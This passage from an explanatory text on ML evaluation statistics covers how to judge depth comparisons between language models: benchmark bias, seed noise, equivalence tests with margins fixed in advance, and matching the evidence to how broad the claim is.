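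BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, had a similar effect in a comparison of two models, both trained with an executed depth of 32 layers. The standard model and the plain looped model had nearly equal losses (2.4395 and 2.4371), yet the looped model's 13-task average was 1.66 points higher. BoolQ, on which the standard model scored 47 and the looped model 61, accounted for 1.06 of those points. Models this weak probably favor one answer on a yes-or-no test, and a change in that bias can move the score a lot without any improvement in reading comprehension.

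A lead can also be small relative to the uncertainty in the averages. At 3B, Loopback averaged 49.45 and the standard model 48.56, and Ouyang and colleagues report a standard error of 0.40 points for each. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.89 has a standard error of 0.57, so it is 1.6 standard errors from zero. A paired analysis would probably give a smaller standard error, but they report only the separate errors.

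In depth comparisons, it is best to choose one main outcome before training, such as validation loss or a fixed average over large benchmarks. Researchers can then use the other benchmarks to find ideas for what to test next.

### When the gap is not significant

A small experiment can produce a non-significant gap whether or not the models are equal, so such a gap is not enough reason to treat them as tied and choose the shallow one for its speed. In the 1,000-question example, the interval from −1.6 to +4.0 points is compatible with both no difference and an improvement that any developer would want.

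An equivalence test can provide evidence for a tie. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest gap that wouldn't matter in practice. The models count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely within plus or minus that margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each edge of the margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests with bounds fixed in advance. Fixing them in advance matters because a margin chosen after seeing the data can always be made wide enough for the models to count as equivalent.

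For the three Loopback seeds, the 90% interval runs from −0.0100 to +0.0033 nats. The two models would just pass as equivalent with a margin of 0.010 nats, but not with 0.005. By the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, 0.010 nats at this loss corresponds to about 5% more parameters. Many studies match their models to within that tolerance, so 0.010 nats would be a defensible margin if someone had set it beforehand.

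Equivalence tests need large samples. Suppose the true gap is zero and exactly one of the two models is correct on 20% of questions. Showing with 80% power that the gap is under 2 points takes about 4,300 questions, and showing that it is under 1 point takes about 17,100. The 1,000-question test could show only that the gap is below 3.5 points. Calling one layer and six layers equally good on Brown and colleagues' tasks would require a test of this kind.

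A gap can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. With a million paired questions and 20% disagreement, the standard error is 0.045 points, so a 0.3-point gap would be highly significant. Someone who set an equivalence margin of 1 point would still treat the models as equivalent and choose by speed or memory.

The same 2026 paper also suggests a null test, which runs the whole comparison on two samples from a single model, where the true difference is zero. For a shape comparison, this would mean training the same shape with two seeds and putting both models through the pipeline meant for the deep and shallow ones. If the pipeline reports a significant difference, the error bars don't account for seed noise.

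### Four claims of rising scope

The evidence needed depends on how general the claim is. A test that treats questions as the random sample can support only a claim about the two models tested, however many questions it uses. A claim about a training recipe needs a sample of training runs, and broader claims need a sample of model sizes or of recipes.

| Claim | One observation is | Evidence needed |
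|---|---|---|
| This deep checkpoint is more accurate than this shallow one | a question | A paired test with enough questions, corrected for questions that share a passage |
| This recipe produces better models with the deep shape than with the shallow one | a training run | Several new seeds per shape, after equal tuning |
| The deep shape wins throughout a range of sizes | a model size | Repeated comparisons at several sizes, including both ends of the range, with the same matching rule |
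| Depth helps transformer decoders at a fixed parameter count | a training recipe | Comparisons that vary the data, tokenizer, optimizer and residual design, preferably from more than one laboratory |

The Gemma comparison could support a claim about these two checkpoints if the Gemma Team released the per-question results. That claim would be enough for deciding which of the two models to deploy. Variation between training seeds doesn't matter for that decision because neither model will be retrained.

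For a claim about a training recipe, the number of runs matters more than the number of questions. Loopback's win over the plain looped model at 191M passes this test, but its win over the standard model at the same size does not. The two Gemma shapes would need at least a second run each, which is expensive at 9 billion parameters. A team that can't afford this could measure seed noise on smaller models, but it isn't safe to assume the noise is no larger at full size, because the bad runs in *PolyPythias* occurred only at the largest size.

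The depth sweep by Ouyang and colleagues supports the claim that 24-layer standard models beat 64-layer ones across the size range tested, because the 24-layer model won at both sizes by many times the seed noise. It doesn't support the same claim for 24 layers over 16, because that gap was within the seed noise at the smaller size. Two sizes are also a small sample, and since the best depth tends to rise with model size, a winner at 778M parameters could well lose at 7 billion.

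A claim about transformer decoders in general has to hold when the architecture and the other choices fixed within a single recipe change. When Wang and colleagues replaced standard residual connections with Hyper-Connections, the effect of depth reversed, a shift of 0.053 nats, or about 17 times the seed standard deviation estimated above. To support such a broad claim on a fixed budget, an experimenter would therefore do better to run two or three seeds per shape and use the rest of the budget to test more recipes.
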